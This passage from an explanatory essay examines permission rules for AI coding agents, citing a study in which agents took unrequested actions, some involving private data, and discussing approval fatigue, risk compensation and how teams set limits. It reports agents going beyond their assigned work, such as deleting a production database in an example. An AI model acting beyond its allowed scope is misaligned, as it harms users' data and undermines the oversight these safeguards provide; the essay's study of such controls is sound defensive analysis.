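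The rules protected people poorly because 114 of the 140 were "ask" rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. For private data, a "never" rule would have stopped every unrequested action without blocking any assigned work, but 23 of the 35 people chose "ask". That choice was reasonable, because they could not have known when they wrote the rule that "never" would not block any assigned work.

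People in all three groups felt similarly in control, even though the group with rules stopped fewer unrequested actions. The actions were imaginary, and nearly two in five went too far, so the study is weak evidence about rare events. Its lesson for developers is that a limit protects them from a hasty approval only if it blocks the action outright, since an "ask" rule for deleting a production database still produces a permission prompt.

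### Do safeguards invite more risk?

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard makes it seem less dangerous. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that easy ways to undo an agent's mistakes could have this effect. Developers might let agents guess more often to avoid interruptions, while other people bear the consequences of the failures. The paper proposes lowering an agent's reputation score whenever the system has to undo its work, which is another frequent small penalty.

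The argument is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it with coding agents. In Yan's study, people who had set rules approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for people who approved everything by hand. They may have felt that their rules already protected them. Another possible explanation is that people who strongly objected to an action had already blocked it with a "never" rule, leaving more willing people to answer the prompts. This selection cannot explain the whole difference, because people with rules stopped fewer unrequested actions even when automatic blocks are counted.

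Taking more risk is often a sensible response to a safeguard. A developer with a tested backup has less reason to read every command. The safeguard does more harm than good only if the extra risk outweighs the protection. If a check prevents 89% of catastrophes, a developer would have to run about nine times as many equally risky sessions to cancel the benefit. Anthropic reports that auto mode users in its Team and Enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests, though these users may have been more productive anyway. If their sessions also rose by 25%, the risk with such a check would still be 86% lower than before.

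Risk compensation is more dangerous when a safeguard covers one kind of harm and the developer relaxes about another. Suppose deletions waste an average of 3 minutes a session and data leaks waste half a minute. Backups reduce the time lost to deletions to 12 seconds. If the developer then feels safe enough to give the agent access to customer records, and leaks waste ten times as much time as a result, the total rises from 3.5 minutes a session to 5.2.

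### Who sets the limits

A limit on what an agent can do doesn't depend on the developer's sense of risk in each session, but the person who decides how strict to make it may also underweight rare events. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* argues that even a physician with long experience may act as if a rare harm were less likely than it is, because a few recent or memorable cases influence the physician more than the full record does. The manager of a software team could make the same mistake.

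Interviews in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* suggest that teams building agents are sometimes reluctant to add safeguards that might limit performance, even when they recognize the danger. One practitioner described working "with our eyes closed" to save time and fixing any damage afterwards.

People who set limits can draw on the records of many developers, which makes them more likely to have seen at least one failure. They also benefit from deciding before the work starts. In the earlier warning experiment with a 1-in-1,000 loss, people who read the full odds and committed to 100 plays in advance took the risk less often than people who chose one play at a time.

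That second advantage can shrink over time if the limits are easy to change. Suppose a team of ten has permissions narrow enough to reduce catastrophes to 1 in 100,000 sessions. Its manager can expect a catastrophe about every ten years, but may hear every week from a developer whose work the limits have delayed. Each exception saves time immediately and probably does no harm, so the manager, like a developer answering permission prompts, learns from a record that rarely includes any harm. Exceptions that expire at the end of the day would at least stop one hurried decision from becoming permanent.
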